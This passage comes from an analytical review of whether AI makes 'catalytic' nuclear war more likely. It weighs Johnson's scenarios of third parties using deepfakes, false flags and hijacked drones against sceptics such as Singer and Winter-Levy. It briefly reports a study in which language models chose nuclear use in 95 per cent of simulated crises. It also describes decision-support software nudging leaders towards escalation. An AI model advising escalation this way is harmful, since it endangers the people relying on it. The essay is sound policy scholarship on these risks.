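The experiment did not include drones, a nuclear-armed opponent or a third party trying to frame someone. It also isn't obvious which of its attacks a hijacking most resembles. To B, the strike on the headquarters looks like an open attack by A's armed forces, and the cadets favoured the more intense responses when an attack was open. If B takes A's denial seriously, the milder responses become more relevant. The experiment therefore tests, in a general form, the step from a deniable attack to retaliation, but the step from a hijacked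 drone to a wider war still rests on argument.

### From a conventional clash to nuclear use

Horowitz and colleagues say little about how the clash C starts would turn nuclear, beyond warning of a "slippery slope" from crisis to war. Other parts of their paper describe some possible steps. A drone might hit a command system that controls both conventional and nuclear forces. A government that fears a quick defeat might put its nuclear forces on higher alert, let field commanders decide when to fire, or strike first. C could make nuclear escalation more likely by choosing a target that B needs for nuclear operations.

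SIPRI's June 2025 paper examines this last step in more detail. It covers how military AI outside nuclear weapons and their command systems could still lead to nuclear use. One route is the loss of equipment that serves both conventional and nuclear forces, which can look like an attack on the nuclear deterrent. American early-warning satellites, for example, detect both conventional and nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launchers can fire missiles with either kind of warhead. In the example of A and B, if B's headquarters also passed orders to its nuclear missile units, B might think that A was preparing to disarm it.

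SIPRI describes decision-support software as a second route to escalation. Such software may organise information, predict events or recommend actions. Even a system that only organises information can nudge users towards an escalatory conclusion by how it presents the facts. A third route is the fear of losing a second-strike capability, which more autonomous weapons and sensors could heighten, especially in states with small arsenals. The danger also depends on each state's nuclear posture. Russia and the United States can launch within minutes, whereas China and India typically keep warheads apart from launchers in peacetime, which leaves more time to discover a mistake.

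The war in Ukraine is evidence against this argument. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian bases for nuclear-capable bombers and against an early-warning radar. In 2024 Russia added drones to the aerospace attacks that its doctrine lists as possible grounds for nuclear use, but it has not responded to these strikes with nuclear weapons. Attacks on nuclear-related targets therefore don't automatically lead to nuclear war. Still, Russia knew who had attacked it, and Ukraine has no nuclear weapons to follow up with, so B would have more to fear from A than Russia had from Ukraine.

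Horowitz (2026) gives another reason to doubt the final step. Nuclear-armed states already plan for the possibility of losing a conventional war, so even a rapid defeat need not make them abandon restraint. He adds that this argument is weaker where conventional and nuclear forces share command systems, because a purely conventional war could then put nuclear forces at risk.

SIPRI's paper mentions adversaries who exploit weaknesses in AI systems and warns that conflicts with many participants are easier to misread, but it does not consider a third party that provokes a conflict between two states. It therefore supports the claim that a conventional clash involving AI could become nuclear, but offers no evidence that a third party would start such a clash. Horowitz's 2026 article mentions third parties only briefly, as actors that might hack or deceive early-warning software.

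### How automation could buy time

Horowitz and colleagues see possible benefits in automation as well as dangers. Software that sorts large amounts of satellite and drone data could show leaders what an enemy's forces are doing almost as it happens. This might help B after the attack on its headquarters. If A had decided to widen the war, B would expect to see A's troops, aircraft and supplies moving, so clear evidence that they weren't would be a reason to wait. Drones could also relay messages when satellites fail, which would help the two governments stay in contact.

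Faster detection gives leaders more time to think, but faster reactions leave them less. Horowitz and colleagues add that an automated response may help one side if only that side has it, but leave both worse off if both do. For instance, B might use quick detection to check A's story, but it would lose that benefit if A's weapons also reacted quickly and B felt it had to fire first.

Automation can also prevent accidents, because machines do routine tasks reliably and don't get tired. That would lower the risk of accidental escalation, but it could also make C's trick more convincing, because B would be less ready to believe that a drone with an excellent safety record had attacked the wrong target. In 2019, Horowitz and colleagues left open whether automation would make nuclear war more or less likely overall. Seven years later, Horowitz still found the evidence too limited to support even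 a weak empirical claim.

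## The argument that AI makes catalytic nuclear war practicable

Horowitz and colleagues imagined a hostile state widening a conventional fight between its enemies. James Johnson, then at Dublin City University, goes further in *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*. He argues that a group without nuclear weapons may become able to cause a nuclear war between two states that have them, and that this is fast becoming easier than obtaining a bomb. If he is right, guarding uranium and plutonium deals with only part of the danger from terrorists.

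Johnson defines catalytic war more broadly than Kobe, whose chain of retaliation began with a real attack. Johnson also counts a simulated attack, such as a false alert, that makes striking first look like the best or only choice. He also includes acts that widen a war already under way, so the drone hijacking described in the last section would qualify.

### Why deception may be easier than obtaining a bomb

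To set off a nuclear explosion itself, a group must steal a weapon, or steal the material for one and build a working device. Johnson reports that experts consider this extremely unlikely, though some worry about security in the smaller nuclear-armed states. A group that deceives nuclear-armed states into using their own weapons needs no nuclear material. Johnson extends Schelling's idea of the "power to hurt" to include the power to make others hurt each other.

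The group might also be harder to deter than the plotters of the 1960s. The old objection was that a plotter would run enormous risks, but Johnson replies that a terrorist group with apocalyptic aims may not care about them. This weakens an important reason for not trying, but doesn't explain why a group would want to start such a war. Johnson says he is writing about the means available to such groups, not their motives, and he concedes in his notes that explaining what anyone hoped to gain would take further assumptions. The nearest evidence he offers is that al-Qaeda sought nuclear weapons and wanted to use them. But a group like that might prefer an attack it could claim to one that worked only if nobody knew who was behind it.

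Johnson's claim that deception is easier than acquiring a bomb relies on a 2009 study that Jason Fritz wrote for an international commission on nuclear disarmament. Fritz warned that terrorists might find it easier to break into nuclear command and control, and perhaps launch a weapon, than to build or buy one. His study predates most of the AI Johnson has in mind. It is also partly about seizing control of weapons, and Johnson thinks it highly unlikely that a non-state group could send a submarine a valid launch order.

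Johnson adds in his notes that an attack on command networks would take long preparation and detailed knowledge of the target's equipment and procedures, which puts it beyond less capable groups. He expects AI to lower this barrier, mainly by making it easier to distort the information that leaders rely on. His case is therefore strongest for deceptions that don't involve the command networks. The comparison with building a nuclear weapon also sets a low bar, since something can be easier than that and still be very hard.

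Other writers had considered a cruder method, in which terrorists explode a real nuclear device and a state gets the blame. The Nautilus Institute's *Non-state terrorism and inadvertent nuclear war* examines how nuclear terrorism might lead states in Northeast Asia into war. Johnson adds that the group could falsely claim that the victim's rival had approved the attack. He thinks nobody would believe the rival's denials in a crisis. But he notes that the rival might identify the group and attack it, which would show that the two were not allies.

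### Information overload, automation and disinformation

In his summary for the Modern War Institute, Johnson names three conditions that would make a deception more dangerous: information complexity, greater automation of nuclear command and control, and disinformation.

Information complexity means that leaders receive more data than they can check. The US Air Force describes the problem with four Vs: data arrives in greater volume, at higher velocity and in a wider variety of formats, and its veracity suffers because much of it is noise or repetition. Johnson argues that in a crisis this makes it harder to tell where a report came from and whether to trust it. He thinks leaders who feel they lack vital information may abandon their usual caution and strike first. More data also gives them more chances to see a pattern that isn't there.

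Automation is meant to help with the overload, but it creates a dependence on software. Johnson cites VRYAN, a Soviet computer program meant to warn leaders if the United States was preparing a surprise nuclear attack. Officials often fed it biased data, and the results increased the Kremlin's fear of an American first strike. However, no outsider had tampered with the program, and no war followed.

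There may be little time to catch such errors. According to Johnson, staff at the North American Aerospace Defense Command have less than three minutes to assess and confirm the first signs of an attack. He concedes that modern systems have so many backups that a single fault is unlikely to start a war. He worries more about several failures at once, where a malfunction in one system sets off alarms in others. Automation bias would make this worse, since operators might overlook both false alarms and real attacks. Of these two errors, an instigator needs the false alarm. Johnson's terminology is inconsistent on this distinction, since he calls a "Type II error" a false negative in one passage and a false positive in another.

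Johnson expected that amateurs would soon be able to make realistic fake video, audio and documents cheaply and in large numbers. He doubted that detection would keep up, and quoted an estimate by the computer scientist Hany Farid that 100 to 1,000 times as many people work on manipulating content as on detecting it. He also cited research suggesting that people's existing beliefs, rather than their gullibility, determine whether they accept a fake. A forgery that is easy to disprove might therefore still convince a government that already expects the worst of its rival.

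His examples include the 2016 false report about Israel and Pakistan, which a later section examines. In 2014, hoaxers used text messages and a fake video to warn people in St Mary Parish, Louisiana, of a toxic leak. In 2017, fake alerts told American defence personnel to leave the Korean peninsula. A workshop report that Johnson cites describes six episodes between August 2017 and January 2018 in which social media played a role in Asia-Pacific conflicts that might turn nuclear. These cases show that false reports circulate and sometimes reach officials, but none led a state to use force. Most did not need AI. The clearest exception is a 2019 theft in which criminals used voice-imitating software to defraud a British energy company.

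In the journal article, Johnson adds a fourth condition, the number of hostile pairs of nuclear-armed states. The article lists India and Pakistan, the United States with each of Russia, China and North Korea, and perhaps India and China. Each pair is another target for an instigator, and the two states in it may have different rules about when to retaliate.

These conditions can reinforce one another. For example, a state with too much data will probably use software to sort it, and a fake that gets past the software may look verified when it reaches leaders.

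### Intuitive judgement under stress

Johnson treats AI as something that aggravates human error, and does not think that technology causes wars by itself. He puts most weight on how people think under pressure. Psychologists distinguish fast, intuitive "System I" thinking from slow, analytical "System II" thinking. Johnson argues that leaders will rely more on System I when they are short of time, overloaded with information and using unfamiliar technology.

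A single false report could become a settled belief. People tend to give too much weight to the first thing they hear, which psychologists call anchoring. They then tend to read ambiguous evidence as support for what they already think. A government that has just received a warning of attack may see a routine troop movement as preparation for that attack and dismiss its rival's denial as a lie.

Johnson's historical evidence for this comes from two crises. During the Suez crisis of 1956, a tendency to treat unrelated and even unconfirmed events as parts of one enemy plan may have led people to misread warning data. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States took a false report of an imminent Soviet attack seriously and ignored a credible one. Both cases are relevant to the third link, in which leaders come to hold a false belief, but they do not support the fourth, because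 neither mistake led to an attack.

Some of the psychological research Johnson cites could also count against his argument. One finding is that people readily accept information that lets them avoid an unpleasant choice. Few choices are more unpleasant than starting a nuclear war, so a leader might seize on any sign that the alarm is false. The research also concerns human judgement in general, while governments usually decide in groups.

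### When both rivals are victims

Johnson takes the idea of the "double-sided" attack, in which each rival blames the other, from Herbert Lin's 2012 article on escalation in cyberspace. If only one state is attacked, its rival can deny responsibility calmly. If both are attacked, each can point to real damage and thinks the other's complaint is a cover story. The first state to retaliate then appears to confirm the other's suspicions.

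With a second victim, the instigator also has to worry about a second investigation. Suppose, for illustration, that a state has a 50 per cent chance of detecting the fraud in time, and a 20 per cent chance of striking back if it doesn't. A one-sided attack then leads to a strike 10 per cent of the time. A double-sided attack on two states that don't talk to each other leads to at least one strike 19 per cent of the time, because each has a 10 per cent chance of striking. But if a state that detects the fraud can convince the other, a strike is possible only when both miss it, which happens 25 per cent of the time. In that case there is a 36 per cent chance that at least one of them strikes, so the overall chance of a strike is 9 per cent.

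The double-sided attack is therefore much more dangerous only if the rivals can't or won't compare what they know. Johnson expects mistrust to keep them from doing so in a crisis. That is plausible, but it makes his argument depend heavily on how well the two governments communicate.

### Scenario one: a false flag in computer networks

Johnson illustrates his argument with fictional scenarios. In all of them, he assumes that two nuclear-armed rivals are already in a crisis, that each lacks some information about the other, and that the technology exists or soon will. These assumptions make the later links more likely to hold.

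In the first scenario, a non-state group deceives both State B and State C, perhaps by manipulating their data or flooding social media. Nobody traces the operation to the group. B concludes that C is about to attack and strikes first, and C regards the strike as unprovoked aggression.

The first two links are assumptions. Johnson doesn't say what the group wants, and he calls an attempt to start a nuclear war "sub-rational". He thinks the group would need less technical skill than a nuclear weapons programme requires, but it would still have to gather intelligence and work in secret. He doesn't explain how the deception would get past analysts in both countries. The third link has more support. Johnson cites Lin and the psychological research to argue that leaders in a crisis will not investigate carefully. This helps explain why they might blame the wrong state, but it doesn't show that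 any leaders have done so and gone to war.

Johnson again assumes B's decision to strike, and ends the scenario without explaining how the war becomes nuclear. Johnson gives no alternative ending for this scenario, although there are obvious ones, such as B waiting or responding with a cyberattack of its own. Johnson covers B's choice in a single sentence, even though it matters more than anything else in the scenario.

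### Scenario two: false reports of missile movements

The second scenario begins during tension between States A and B. A third party fills social media and public mapping sites with fake satellite images and other false data, which seem to show A's mobile missile launchers moving suspiciously. B can't tell whether the reports are true. In the journal article, public pressure pushes B to escalate. In the Modern War Institute version, the pressure comes from B's own military command, and B launches what it believes is a pre-emptive strike.

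Johnson has evidence for part of the second link, since false reports about military matters have spread online and some have reached officials. Influencing a government's assessment of an enemy's nuclear forces is a further step. Nuclear-armed states have their own intelligence, and B could look for the launchers with satellites or aircraft before acting. A fake might be most effective if A's launchers really were moving for some innocent reason, since B's own sensors would then seem to confirm it.

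Johnson's scenario supports the third link with argument alone, and it assumes an instigator and B's decision to use force. Johnson doesn't show the fifth link in either version, since he doesn't say that anyone uses nuclear weapons.

Johnson concedes that the scenario could end differently. Software for detecting fakes might expose the reports or their source before they do serious harm. A might also reassure B through diplomats or private channels. Social media companies have had some success in slowing such campaigns, although he thinks the campaigns are very hard to stop once they have spread widely.

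In a note to the 2021 article, Johnson writes that planting a false story on social media would be fairly easy but would probably do little to raise the risk of catalytic escalation. For example, the source might lack credibility or the timing might be wrong. He therefore says that any assessment must consider both whether a third party can carry out the attack and whether the attack would lead to escalation. By the reasoning of the five links, easily made fakes add little to the overall risk if almost all of them fail at a later link.

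### Scenario three: a fake video of commanders

The third scenario involves the fake video mentioned earlier, which shows State B's commanders planning a first strike on State C. A third state hires hackers to make the video and leak it into C's AI-supported intelligence system. C responds with force. B fears that C is trying to kill its leaders and quickly escalates.

This scenario is more conventional than Johnson's central claim suggests because a government is behind it, so it provides little evidence about whether a terrorist group could do the same. Governments have more money and better intelligence, but they have more to lose if caught. Johnson again notes that the scenario needs further assumptions to explain why the instigator expects to benefit.

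Progress in faking images and voices supports the claim that someone could make such a video, but Johnson does not show that an intelligence service would accept it. Analysts would presumably ask how the recording was obtained, check whether anything else confirmed it, and look for signs that B's forces were preparing to attack. The third link depends on Johnson's stated assumption that B and C already see each other as enemies and so suspect the worst. He imagines the decisions to use force. The journal article says only that the first of these decisions has "strategic consequences", so the reader must infer the nuclear stage.

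Johnson concedes that someone could detect the deception at any step on the way to war. The two sides might also avoid escalation if either showed restraint or tried to see the situation from the other's point of view.

The journal article contains another scenario that is not in the shorter essay. An insurgent group working for State A flies a swarm of small drones over State B to gather intelligence. B thinks no insurgent group could own such technology, so it blames A and expects an attack. This is hardly catalytic escalation in the narrower sense, because nobody in the scenario sets out to start a war. B is also partly right to blame A, since the group does work for A.

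Across the scenarios, Johnson's evidence mostly concerns the second and third links. He has real cases of false information spreading and of officials misreading a situation. He supports the first, fourth and fifth links with argument alone or assumes them. He seems aware of this, because he ends the article by proposing wargames to test whether his aggravating conditions make people more likely to escalate.

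### From the article to the book

*AI and the bomb* (Johnson, 2023) has one chapter on catalytic war, alongside chapters on inadvertent escalation and what Johnson calls the AI security dilemma. A security dilemma arises when one state's defensive measures frighten another into arming itself. Johnson thinks AI makes it worse because breakthroughs may come suddenly, civilian technology can have military uses, and private companies control much of the development. Apart from catalytic war, most of the dangers he describes can arise without a third party instigating them.

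The book opens with a fictional "flash war" between the United States and China in 2025, a story Johnson had already published in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022). A Taiwanese patrol boat sinks a Chinese uncrewed vessel at 06:30. False flags and deepfakes worsen the crisis, but Johnson never says who is behind them. Each government then follows the recommendations of an AI adviser. By 07:50 China's leaders have authorised a conventional strike on American bases, and five minutes later the American system recommends a limited nuclear attack. After the war, nobody can fully explain the machines' reasoning.

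In the same 2022 article, however, Johnson wrote that AI alone was unlikely to be a "strategic game changer" and would instead reinforce the effects of other advanced weapons. He also thought AI was unlikely to change nuclear command and control much in the near term, since experts and governments broadly agreed that machines should not make launch decisions. AI might even make a third party's task harder by detecting intruders in networks or guarding nuclear sites against saboteurs.

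Reviewers received Johnson's book warmly. Arms Control Today's *Nuclear Deterrence* (2023) ranked it above every other recent book on preventing nuclear war, and Modern Diplomacy's *AI and the Bomb* (2024) called it "extremely perceptive". The Arms Control Today reviewer saw the catalytic chapter as a new version of an old worry about the spread of nuclear weapons: even if no more states acquire them, more states and groups may become able to exploit existing arsenals. The review repeats Johnson's claim that this is becoming more plausible, but does not examine how often an attempt would succeed. Stratheia's *AI and the Bomb* highlighted Johnson's idea of a fifth wave of deterrence theory, which studies what happens when machines take over some human roles.

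The Arms Control Today review also points out that Johnson uses "AI" as shorthand for a group of technologies that includes cyberspace, satellite navigation and 3D printing. This is convenient for a book about modern nuclear risk, but it makes the argument about catalytic war harder to assess, because a danger that comes from hacking or social media may exist with or without AI.

### The 2024 article on the stability–instability paradox

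Johnson (2024), in *Revisiting the ‘stability–instability paradox’ in AI-enabled warfare*, turned to wars that rivals start themselves. The paradox, which the political scientist Glenn Snyder described in the 1960s, is that two states may feel freer to fight small wars if each has a second-strike capability. Scholars disagree about how safe those small wars are. Under the "red-line model", fear of nuclear war keeps the fighting limited. Under the "brinkmanship model", any clash could get out of control, and governments use that risk to win concessions. Johnson favours the brinkmanship model.

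The disagreement matters for the fifth link. If the red-line model is right, an instigator who provokes a border war will probably get only a border war, but if the brinkmanship model is right, any such war could become nuclear even though neither government wants that. Johnson doubts that better technology removes the danger. He cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote that better brakes would not make a game of Chicken safer, because the drivers would go faster. Similarly, AI that improved early warning might encourage governments to take greater risks.

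The article moves the flash war to 2030 and adds a second story, in which China invades Taiwan. Chinese drones that have lost contact with their controllers disable an American aircraft carrier. An American bomber then strikes the base of China's nuclear submarines, and China detonates a nuclear device high above the sea near Hawaii. Both stories are about accidental and inadvertent escalation, since the second has no instigator and false flags are still only background in the first. Johnson suggests that the flash war might have ended differently if human commanders had given themselves more time to think.

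Johnson concludes that the stories support the brinkmanship model, although he says elsewhere that they illustrate ideas rather than prove them. The stories also don't quite meet his own standard for a good scenario, which is that it should test a hypothesis that could turn out to be false and that goes beyond "all other things being equal". Both of his hypotheses include a version of that qualification.

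His most recent work pays more attention to differences between leaders. *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that flexible leaders who think in probabilities may trust, question or overrule a machine's advice differently from leaders who hold firmly to a doctrine. If so, the 2021 argument about intuitive thinking needs refining, because the same forgery might convince one leader and fail with another.

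### Johnson's safeguards

Johnson doubts that threats of punishment would stop an instigator with little to lose, so he looks for ways to make deception less effective. The 2021 article recommends that states make nuclear weapons and their networks harder to attack, partly by using software that detects fakes. It also recommends improving control procedures with more backups and better authentication of orders, and limiting the damage from mistakes by training staff, checking warnings against independent sources and sharing data after accidents.

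He warns that technical fixes can create new weaknesses by making systems more complicated. A treaty against cyberattacks on nuclear command systems would do little to restrain a group that had not signed it. In 2022 he added that states should keep nuclear systems as simple as possible and separate them from conventional ones. The book suggests that a ban on using AI to enhance nuclear forces might be a useful first step in arms control.

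Johnson also lists broader changes that would give leaders more time or fewer reasons to fire first. States could reduce their arsenals, take weapons off high alert, store warheads apart from missiles or promise not to use nuclear weapons first. He admits verifying such promises would be difficult. Of his proposals, taking weapons off alert and storing warheads separately depend least on his account of AI, because they would slow a mistaken launch whether the false warning came from a forger, a rival or a faulty sensor.

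## The argument that AI adds little to the risk

Johnson notes that many people have considered catalytic nuclear war unworkable, and argues that AI is changing this. Other writers doubt that AI adds much to the danger of nuclear war, but discussions of their work often run three different claims together:

- No government will let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons.
- AI will not weaken deterrence much, because states will still be able to retaliate after an attack.
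- An outsider still has no workable way to make two nuclear-armed states use their weapons on each other.

Only the claim about outsiders directly contradicts Johnson, and recent sceptics discuss it least. No critic seems to have answered his article point by point. A sceptical reply to him has to draw on Kahn's old objection about the risks the plotter runs and on research into how wars begin.

### Will machines make launch decisions?

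In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, Singer (2026) argues that political leaders would never let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons, because they would see the decision as the most important of their lives and they rarely lack confidence in their own judgement. Peter W. Singer, who writes about military technology, published the essay in the online magazine AI Frontiers, partly in response to press coverage of *AI Arms and Influence*. In that study's simulated crises, language models turned to nuclear weapons 95 per cent of the time. Singer thinks we can learn little about real governments from such results, because they matter only if a leader has already given the decision to a machine or will do what it advises.

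He argues that even proposing this in a democracy would end a career. Only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to share power. In China, the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also heads the Communist Party, holds the authority to launch.

Singer also thinks armed forces have little use for AI in nuclear decisions. They want it for repeatedly finding and hitting moving targets, as in the 2026 war with Iran, when American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in four weeks. Nuclear weapons are mostly for large targets that planners chose long ago. He cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. This is weak evidence, since China might not advertise such a project.

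Horowitz reaches a similar view in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Leaders want to control how a conflict escalates, and armed forces want weapons that work. Predictions of automated launch often assume that both will act against those interests.

One reply is that fear may change what leaders want. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* describes wargames run by the researcher Jacquelyn Schneider. Players learned that their launch orders might not get through, and those who feared a complete loss of command often wanted to automate their nuclear forces. However, the game is deliberately short and stressful, and a player gives up less by automating than a president would. Horowitz expects states that doubt their second-strike capability to be more tempted by automation, and thinks autocrats may prefer machines to officers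 who might disobey. An autocrat who refuses to share the launch decision may still want a machine to carry it out.

The other reply is that a leader can keep control of the launch decision and still depend on software for the evidence. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* calls human control over launch necessary but insufficient, partly because governments have not agreed on what human control means. The association's earlier review of Johnson's book quotes his view that delegation to machines is a continuum. For example, a system that sorts satellite images may determine what the president is told, even though it has no authority to launch weapons.

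None of this does much to answer the argument about catalytic war. Johnson agrees with part of Singer's case. In *Artificial intelligence in nuclear warfare* (2020), he describes a large gap between popular fears of military AI and what it can do, and blames much of it on films and science fiction. But in his 2021 scenarios, an instigator deceives people, who then decide to use force. An instigator could still try this even if Singer is right that people will always make the decision.

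### What Singer concedes

Singer does argue that AI is raising the risk of nuclear war in general, and he gives three ways in which it is making people more likely to start one.

Arms racing is one of them. Before the First World War, Germany launched about 59 per cent as many large warships as Britain did and still saw itself as a serious competitor. China has long deterred the United States with a much smaller nuclear arsenal, now about 16 per cent the size of the American one. Singer thinks political leaders would not accept being that far behind in AI, because they believe the country in front may win everything and stay ahead for good, so each advance by one side looks like a disaster to the other.

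AI may also lead governments to miscalculate, because they can't count the quality of an enemy's software the way they can count its tanks or missiles. Leaders may also overrate their own systems, especially new ones. Singer, who is trying to calm fears about AI, nevertheless reports that AI-generated fakes have already misled heads of state, including leaders of nuclear powers. This is an observed case of the second link in a catalytic war, in which a deception reaches decision-makers.

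His last concern is speed. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a warning and choose a response. Hypersonic glide weapons can steer around sensors, so the defender detects them later. Singer thinks they could reduce the time to less than ten minutes. AI helps guide these weapons, but the late warning comes mostly from their flight path. He would rather governments regulate such missiles than pursue bans on AI launch decisions, which he regards as symbolic. A slower missile would also give a government more time to expose a forged warning.

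*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, likewise argues that AI's main effect is on how people think about escalation and risk. It rejects the idea that AI will start a nuclear war, but it does not claim that AI adds little to nuclear danger.

### Would AI weaken deterrence?

Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, wrote about AI and mutually assured destruction for Foreign Affairs in 2025 and explained their reasoning in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. To escape retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy all the enemy's nuclear weapons at once, block the order to retaliate, or shoot down the surviving missiles. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect AI to help with each task but doubt that it could give an attacker enough confidence to try.

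Submarines are the biggest obstacle to destroying all of a state's nuclear weapons at once. Radar is of little use under water, so navies mostly listen for submarines across tens of millions of square miles of noisy ocean. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided. AI might combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the defender could confuse it by playing recordings of submarines. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) examined AI, quantum sensors, satellites and advanced acoustics, and found a real but incremental improvement only in the use of AI to process passive sonar, which listens without sending out sound. He concludes that none of these technologies will seriously threaten submarines that can survive today in the near term, but this conclusion doesn't cover states whose submarines are already easy to find.

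Missile defence has other problems. Interceptors have less than half an hour to stop missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound, and decoys usually cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy says a system the United States is considering could cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years. It might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but would not stop an arsenal the size of Russia's.

Command networks are harder to judge, because an attacker might break in through software. But the American network has more than 150 systems, and some nuclear command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter that may tell the commander to retaliate if the country has been destroyed. An attacker also can't test malicious software on the real network without risking discovery.

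History partly supports the sceptics. Lin recalls that in 1996 the head of the US Air Force expected to be able to find and target anything moving on the earth's surface within the first quarter of this century. That period has ended, and states still hide missile launchers. When radar made bombers visible, air forces flew lower and jammed the radar. Lin finds it absurd that a state would let its retaliatory forces become vulnerable without responding. Many of RAND's Complacents had similar doubts about finding hidden launchers.

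Pimpale's reply that one country might get too far ahead for others to respond applies here too. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very fast progress could open "windows of vulnerability". A rival could easily notice an ocean full of new sensors, but might not notice that software had become much better at analyzing existing data. In a partial precedent, the US Navy became good at tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s, but never good enough for a disarming strike.

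Analysts also disagree about how much an attacker needs to destroy. On the classic view of deterrence, destroying 90 per cent of Russia's weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent could still devastate the United States. American policymakers have long given more weight to limiting damage, and on that view losing two cities is far less bad than losing 20. If leaders think this way, AI could make a first strike more tempting long before it could protect the attacker from retaliation.

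### How protecting a second strike could help an instigator

Even if second-strike forces survive, efforts to protect them could create new dangers. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect states to build more warheads, move launchers faster and perhaps let lower-ranking officers authorise a launch. SIPRI adds that a state afraid of falling behind in AI may choose launch on warning. These measures make retaliation more certain, but some would also help an instigator. If more officers can authorise a launch, there are more people a forger could deceive, and a state that plans to launch on warning has less time to detect a forgery.

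The argument about command networks also applies differently to a third party. Winter-Levy points out that an intruder who stays in such a network risks discovery, which could set off an escalatory spiral. That risk should discourage a rival who wants to disable the network quietly. But an instigator who leaves evidence against someone else may want the victim to find the intrusion, and doesn't need the software to work.

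Geist only partly supports the sceptics, for a similar reason. He doubts that AI will expose retaliatory forces, but argues in *Deterrence under uncertainty* that it could still have a huge effect on strategic stability. Karadeniz (2025), reviewing the book under the same title, describes "fog-of-war machines" as one of its most inventive ideas. Lalwani cites Geist's argument that AI could improve military deception and so offset better surveillance. Better deception would help a state hide its launchers, but a third party could use similar tools to fake another state's preparations for war.

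### Who would want a catalytic nuclear war?

The argument from motive is that, even if deception has become easier, it is unclear who would use it to provoke escalation between nuclear-armed states. Johnson's case is most vulnerable on this point because he writes about means and mostly leaves motive aside.

Most plausible instigators would lose heavily if they succeeded. A third great power might rise in rank after its two main rivals destroyed each other, as in the Cold War version, but it would also lose trading partners and might suffer from fallout and a colder climate. Either side might also attack it to stop it from dominating the survivors. A neighbour of the two rivals would be closer to the explosions. An insurgent group that wants to govern a territory needs it to remain habitable.

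An instigator is also much more likely to be caught than to succeed. With the made-up probabilities used earlier for the five links, one attempt in 1,000 ends in nuclear war. If investigators trace three attempts in ten, instigators are caught about 300 times for every nuclear war they start. Nearly all of those plots will have failed, so both intended victims still have their armed forces and now share an enemy. AI may make an attempt easier, but it does not reduce the punishment for being caught.

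This is a strong argument against a calculated plot by a government that expects to survive, but it is weaker if the instigator wants something less than nuclear war. The third state Horowitz and colleagues imagine wants its enemies to fight a longer conventional war, and it may wrongly believe it can stop them from going further. Governments also misjudge such risks. The argument shows that an attempt would usually be foolish, which makes it less likely but doesn't rule it out.

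Johnson's apocalyptic terrorists are the clearest exception, because fear of dying or being caught would not restrain them. But such groups are rare and usually lack the intelligence and technical skill to deceive a nuclear-armed state. The governments that have those skills generally have too much to lose. This mismatch is probably the best reason to think catalytic war has stayed unlikely.

The disagreement therefore depends heavily on whether AI gives reckless groups abilities that only cautious governments used to have. SIPRI says AI-enabled non-nuclear weapons could give technologically limited states, including those without nuclear weapons, new ways to disrupt an opponent's nuclear command systems. This supports Johnson's argument about means, but even a weak state has territory and a government to lose, so it has reason to be cautious. Disrupting command systems may also take different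 skills from persuading a government to blame the wrong enemy.

Johnson can also reply that a dangerous deception need not be elaborate. Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War* opens with a false 2016 report that drew a nuclear warning from Pakistan's defence minister. The report was crude, but the case does not show that anyone wanted a war.

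### How rarely states strike first

Most of Johnson's scenarios need a pre-emptive strike, in which a state attacks because it believes an enemy is about to attack. The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995) that this almost never happens. According to an essay published by the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, Reiter found only three pre-emptive wars in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. The essay's explanation is that rivals can rarely tell whether the other side is preparing to attack or defend.

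Another reason is that pre-emption seldom makes sense, according to Game Theory 101's teaching page *Preemptive War*, because the advantage of striking first is seldom greater than the losses from war. Suppose a government receives a forged warning and believes with probability q that an attack is coming. It expects to lose F if it starts the war and a larger amount, S, if the enemy strikes first. Striking has an expected loss of F and waiting has an expected loss of q × S, so the government should strike only if q is greater than F/S.

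If both sides have secure second-strike forces, striking first reduces a government's losses only slightly. With F at 95 and S at 100, the government should wait unless it is more than 95 per cent sure of an attack. If a first strike could destroy most of the enemy's weapons, F might fall to 40, and the government would need to be only 40 per cent sure. A forgery has to be much more convincing in the first case. So if Winter-Levy and Lalwani are right that second-strike forces will survive, an outside instigator's task remains hard. But the calculation assumes that leaders weigh the consequences calmly, and Johnson's main argument is that they won't in a crisis.

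Reiter's finding is probably the best historical evidence against Johnson, but Reiter counted wars, and the risk from a forgery depends on how often a frightened government strikes. None of his three cases was a war between two states with established nuclear arsenals, and there have been few crises between such states. If there had been 20, for example, and each had carried a one-in-ten chance of a pre-emptive strike, there would be about a 12 per cent chance of seeing no strikes.

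The explanation for the rarity also leaves room for Johnson's argument. If states hold back because they can't read the other side's intentions, a forgery can make them falsely certain. A fake recording of commanders ordering an attack would seem to reveal intentions that troop movements leave unclear. Reiter's evidence also has little bearing on retaliation. In the hijacked drone example, B would be retaliating, because it has really lost its headquarters and believes that the war has already widened.

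### AI as an aid to warning and verification

AI might also make an instigator's task harder. In *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, written for the British policy institute Chatham House, Messmer (2025) suggests that AI could analyse warning data faster and more thoroughly than people can, giving leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis. Horowitz makes the same point, but notes that staff who distrust the system may fail to recognise a false alarm even when the system has correctly identified it.

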